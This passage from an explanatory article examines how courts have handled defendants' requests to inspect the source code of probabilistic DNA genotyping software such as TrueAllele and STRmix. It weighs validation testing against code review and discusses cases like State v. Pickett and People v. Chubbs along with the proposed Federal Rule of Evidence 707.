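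In a validation study, it matters whose DNA is tested as well as how much. In a Brooklyn assault case, a defense lawyer planned to argue that the laboratory had never tested the tool on a group as closely related as the Hasidic Jews of Williamsburg, who probably share more DNA with each other than random New Yorkers do. An expert can find such a gap by reading the validation study, without access to the code.

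### When programs disagree

Perlin's slides also compare several programs on one sample, from the prosecution of Martell Chubbs for a murder in 1977. The slides give the results as logarithms, which correspond to these approximate likelihood ratios:

| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| LRmix | 5.4 billion |
| Lab Retriever | 1.6 trillion |
| LikeLTD, version 4 | 720 trillion |
| STRmix | 25 quadrillion |
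| EuroForMix | 95 quadrillion |
| LikeLTD, version 6 | 1.2 quintillion |
| TrueAllele | 1.6 quintillion |

All the programs' results strongly support the claim that Chubbs contributed. The ratio from EuroForMix, which is open source, was within a factor of four of STRmix's, which fits Garrett and Rudin's view that openness need not make a program worse. But this is a single sample chosen by a competitor, and a larger ratio isn't necessarily more accurate. TrueAllele's ratio is about 300 million times LRmix's, and the ratios from two versions of LikeLTD differ by a factor of more than 1,600.

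Such gaps matter less when every ratio is enormous than in a case like the one in William Thompson's 2023 study, where STRmix and TrueAllele produced ratios in different categories of support.

Testing can partly check whether a program's ratios are too high, even though no sample has a known correct ratio. If a program's model is right, the average ratio for people who did not contribute is 1. No more than about one in 1,000 of them should then get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, because a larger share would push the average above 1. That would be at most about 28 of the 28,000 comparisons by Matthews and colleagues, and the Forensic Statistical Tool produced only one such result, with or without the hidden function. This counts in the tool's favor, at least for those samples. But the same check could not directly confirm a ratio of 1.6 quintillion, because that would take quintillions of comparisons.

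### Which errors each method can find

Tests on known samples are better than code review for discovering that a model handles degraded DNA badly or too often indicates that innocent people contributed to a sample. A code reviewer might find that the program calculates drop-out exactly as its developers intended and still not know whether their assumptions hold for a swab from a gun.

Code review is better than testing at finding faults that appear only under unusual conditions, because a test may never create those conditions. In *State v. Chun* (2008), an unrelated New Jersey case about a breath-testing device called the Alcotest, code reviewers found a fault that could produce a wrong reading in some cases where a driver gave a third breath sample. Such an error need not make all of a program's results worthless. The state's supreme court required a correction, but it held that the device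 was generally reliable and allowed its results to be used subject to conditions.

DNA software has had similar faults. *Opening the Black Box*, an article for defense lawyers by Lacambra, Matthews and Walsh, reports that independent researchers found programming errors in STRmix that had produced false results in 60 of 4,500 cases in Queensland, Australia. A small validation study could miss errors that affect only about 1.3 percent of cases. Reading code has limits too. The Forensic Statistical Tool has more than 30,000 lines of code, and the article says that Adams could examine it only superficially in his first review. TrueAllele has more than five times as many lines.

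Neither testing nor reading the code can establish how many people contributed to a crime scene sample. In one of the gun cases that Dwyer decided in 2017, an analyst using the Forensic Statistical Tool assumed three contributors and got a ratio of 52.4 million against Johnnie Jackson. According to Dwyer, when the laboratory reanalyzed the mixture with STRmix, it concluded that there were four contributors, too many for either program to calculate a ratio. In David Seepersad's case, the count rose from two to three, and the ratio against him rose from 172 million to a figure many orders of magnitude larger. Even a perfect program would have depended on the analyst's count. A defense expert with a working copy of the program could at least find out how much the count matters in a particular case.

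## What have courts and rule makers decided about access?

American courts disagree about whether a defendant may see the source code of DNA mixture software. New York's highest court and appeals courts in Pennsylvania and California ruled against defendants who objected to TrueAllele's secrecy, while a New Jersey appeals court ruled for one. The courts in California, New York and New Jersey expected the defense to show a "particularized" need for the code, but disagreed about what was enough to show it and how far validation studies could replace a review of the code.

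### Rulings against access

*Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012) was about whether TrueAllele's result was admissible. Perlin's match statistic was 1 in 189 billion, while other experts had calculated 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 23 million. The Pennsylvania court held that the trial judge could admit Perlin's testimony. It reasoned that scientists can validate a computerized process even if the public cannot see the source code, and it cited peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele.

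The court in *Foley* was deciding whether the evidence was admissible. Garrett and Rudin describe the case as denying a request for independent scientists to review the software, which makes it sound like a ruling on disclosure. The court did not explain why a defense expert could not read the code in confidence.

A California court took up that question three years later in the case of Martell Chubbs, who was charged with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. A private laboratory had calculated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would have the main male DNA profile in the sample. TrueAllele then produced a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs's lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence against him, and argued that she needed the code to question Perlin about the gap between the two figures.

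In *People v. Chubbs*, the trial judge ordered disclosure of the TrueAllele code and was willing to issue a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecutors refused to hand it over, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. Three judges of the California Court of Appeal reversed the disclosure order in 2015.

California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless this would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The judges applied a test from civil lawsuits, under which the party who wants the secret must show specifically that it is relevant and necessary. Chubbs's expert, Allan Jamieson, had declared that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but he had not explained how he would use the code or what it might reveal. Chubbs already had TrueAllele's patents, manuals and published articles, and Cybergenetics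 had offered to run some more tests for the defense. The judges also held that the right to confront witnesses did not entitle him to privileged information before trial.

The criticism of Jamieson's declaration was fair, but the test is hard to pass because an expert who has never seen the code can describe the kinds of error it might contain but can't identify an actual one. In 2015 the defense could not yet cite New York's Forensic Statistical Tool as an example, because no defense expert had read its code.

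Garrett and Rudin do not include *Chubbs* in their survey of the rulings, although it is a close counterpart to the New Jersey decision they praise. It has little formal weight because the court did not publish it in the official reports, and California's rules generally forbid lawyers and judges to cite unpublished opinions.

Garrett and Rudin discuss *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele as reliable. The court called it a "legitimate concern" that the technology was proprietary and that its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies. But it thought evidence of reliability and the method's acceptance among scientists tempered this concern. It also required the defense to show a particularized need for access. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

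The right to confront witnesses may achieve little, as an earlier stage of *Wakefield* shows. In 2019 a lower appeals court agreed with the defense that TrueAllele's output was testimonial, but it found no violation because it regarded Perlin as the person making the statement and the defense could cross-examine him.

Garrett and Rudin object that the high court relied on studies by the company and too readily assumed that the program was accurate. Their description is slightly too strong, since the court said that the developer was involved in "many" of the studies, not all. The concern is still substantial, because Perlin took part in most of the peer-reviewed studies, and a developer's own tests are weak grounds for refusing to let an outsider check the program.

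### *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett, and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Traditional analysis identified him as the main source of DNA on the mask. The samples from the revolver could not be analyzed that way, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose software linked him to the gun.

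No appeals court in New Jersey had yet ruled on TrueAllele, and the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing to decide whether scientists generally accepted it. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code and development records.

Cybergenetics was willing to let a defense expert look at the code, but on these terms:

- The company would choose the time and place, supervise the visit and record it on video.
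- The expert would read the code on the company's computer and could take notes only by hand.
- The expert could not bring a phone or tablet.
- Any breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million.

The company at first wanted the defense expert, Nathaniel Adams, to surrender his notes too, but it later dropped this demand. Adams objected that he could not compile or run the code, document his findings properly or email specialists in other fields. Perlin estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He was arguing that reading it was impractical, but his estimate also suggests that an expert would need to search and run the program instead of copying parts of it by hand.

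The defense proposed its own protective order. It would have barred anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product, limited the use of the material to Pickett's defense and kept court filings under seal. But it would have let the expert use software tools and copy relevant lines into a report. The two sides could not agree, and in June 2020 the trial judge denied the request.

The appeals court reversed that decision in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that when the state relies on an expert who uses novel probabilistic genotyping software, a defendant who shows a particularized need may examine the source code under a protective order. The defendant also gets the related records, including bug reports, change logs and test documents. To decide whether the need exists, a judge should consider:

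1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from expert testimony;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

The judges reasoned that TrueAllele combines several sciences, including computer science, so the *Frye* hearing had to consider whether computer scientists would accept it. Nobody outside the company had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a nonprofit, added in a brief that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the state cited. This is a strong reason to want the change logs, given what happened when New York's laboratory rewrote its tool.

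The court was less careful about the Forensic Statistical Tool. It wrote that the code review had shown the tool to be unreliable and that the tool "had to be eliminated". The published measurements do not support so strong a claim, but the reasoning in *Pickett* does not depend on it. Finding the tool's hidden function is enough to show that an outsider can learn something important from code.

Pickett also had better evidence than Chubbs that he needed access. Adams had already reviewed the code of STRmix and the Forensic Statistical Tool, and he explained how defects could change a likelihood ratio and which development records would help him find them. The strength of the prosecution's other evidence does not seem to explain the different results. Chubbs's lawyer said DNA was the only evidence against Chubbs, whereas police officers had seen the shooting for which Pickett was arrested.

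Garrett and Rudin cite New Jersey's *Pickett* decision as a sign that some judges no longer accept claims of reliability without an inspection of the software itself. But their quotation of its holding leaves out the condition that the defendant must first show a particularized need. They criticize New York's high court for imposing a similar burden. The two courts therefore differ less than Garrett and Rudin suggest, although a well-prepared defense can meet New Jersey's requirement more easily.

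### What happened after *Pickett*

The appeals court sent the case back so the trial judge could order disclosure on suitable terms. According to Criminal Legal News, the court said there "must be teeth to the protective order" and named license suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt as possible sanctions. These penalties give a company some protection without requiring an expert to agree in advance to a million-dollar fine.

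On February 16, 2021, less than two weeks after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. They argued that it had "relied on incorrect information" and failed to appreciate important evidence, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). On the same day, STRmix (2021) published a statement disputing some of the claims about its software in the briefs supporting Pickett. The state attorney general later told New Jersey's Supreme Court that the judges had disregarded validation studies and wrongly dismissed the rulings of other states.

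In the appeals court's view, later courts had repeated *Foley*'s reasoning without examining it and had built a "house of cards". *Chubbs* partly fits this description, because the California judges quoted *Foley* and agreed with it, but they also examined the declarations in their own case.

Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had written Upturn's brief, took the decision to mean that a fair trial cannot give way to a company's interest in secrecy (*Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case*, 2021). The law firm Crowell & Moring expected a more limited effect because the court had addressed only reliability disputes at *Frye* hearings. The wording of the holding supports the firm's view, since it covers "novel" software, and a defendant may have a weaker claim once the state's courts have accepted a program.

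### Access by other routes

Some defendants have obtained orders for the code without a favorable appeals ruling in their state. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered access to TrueAllele's code, even though a state court had accepted its secrecy in *Foley*. In Virginia, the defendant Clark Watson obtained an order that Cybergenetics asked a Fairfax County judge to reconsider. An Illinois court ordered disclosure of STRmix's code, and Pickett's lawyers offered the protective order from that case as a model.

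STRmix's owner also offers to let defense experts inspect its code if they accept its conditions, and a judge in Washington, D.C., relied on this offer in 2019. An open offer can spare the defense a long argument about whether it needs the code, but it lets the owner decide how the inspection will work. In Pickett's dispute with Cybergenetics, both sides had accepted that an expert could see the code, but they still spent months arguing over the conditions. A judge who relies on a vendor's offer therefore needs to ask whether the expert can run the program, record what it does and consult colleagues.

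### Sentencing software and facial recognition

Two rulings on other kinds of software show that the outcome depends heavily on what the defense requests. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant argued that a judge had violated due process by considering a score from COMPAS, a risk assessment program whose workings are secret. The state's supreme court rejected the claim, citing the program's proprietary nature and the judge's freedom to decide how much weight to give the score. But it required written warnings for sentencing judges, including one that the score relies on data about groups.

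Garrett and Rudin say these warnings do not help anyone check an individual score. A typing error in a defendant's record, for example, would remain hidden. They also fault the defense for requesting the source code without asking how COMPAS worked or how its developers had used past cases to build it.

*Loomis* is an imperfect guide to DNA cases. It concerned sentencing, where the federal rules of evidence and many state rules do not apply, while juries usually hear likelihood ratios when deciding guilt. The developers of DNA programs have also published their main equations, so the code would give the defense more of what it is missing than it would have in *Loomis*. Defense lawyers still have reason to ask for more than the code, as Pickett's lawyers did when they also requested design documents and test records.

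In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a dispute over facial recognition, another New Jersey appeals court relied on *Pickett*, which prosecutors had attacked two years earlier. The court supported Francisco Arteaga's request for the identity, design, specifications and operation of the program, and for information about the database of faces that police had searched. *Pickett* had concerned an expert's testimony at a hearing on reliability, whereas the software in Arteaga's case had given the police a suspect. Garrett and Rudin welcome the ruling, which fits their view that defendants should be able to examine a system even if it only supplied a lead.

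### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has considered a new rule for machine-generated evidence, but its proposal would not change the standard for most DNA software testimony, because Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on a program. The proposed Rule 707 addresses output that a party offers without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the system but does not know how it works. The version published in August 2025, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces, would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

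According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee had voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some public commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that unreliable AI evidence presented without experts was already a problem in criminal cases. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

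In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not send it out for further comments. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft's explanatory note is more relevant to Garrett's argument than the rule itself. It would have judges consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, whether those people and the opposing party have access to it, and whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works. Garrett has made similar demands. But under the note, a party could overcome a lack of explanation by showing that the system has a low error rate, for example through validation studies.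 Garrett and Rudin would demand more before a court accepted a black box, including proof that an interpretable model could not perform the task.

Judge Valerie Caproni, a member of the committee who attended the May meeting, ordered New York City in 2016 to disclose the Forensic Statistical Tool's code.

Rule 707 was not in force in December 2026 and may never be. The committee planned to hear from technology experts in the fall, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

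Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he writes that the rules already require experts to show that the AI tools they use are reliable, and that the gap concerns non-expert witnesses. The wording of Rule 702 does require this of experts, but the rulings on TrueAllele show that judges can disagree about what proof of reliability requires. Rule 707 would not settle that disagreement for DNA experts.

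### Legislation

State legislatures have paid more attention to facial recognition than to DNA software. Garrett and Rudin point to a Washington State law that requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition, and to publish reports on how the system handles data. They consider the law a good model for oversight, but note that it still permits black box systems.

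Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans reintroduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in the US House in April 2021. The bill would prevent companies from using trade secret claims to restrict access to algorithms used in criminal cases, and it would have NIST vet the programs. Congress had not enacted it when Garrett and Rudin published their article in 2024.

In a court bound by such a law, a defendant like Chubbs would no longer have to overcome a trade secret privilege. The parties could still dispute the terms of inspection, as they did in *Pickett*. The bill also would not require programs to be interpretable, and Garrett and Rudin knew of no American law or bill that did.
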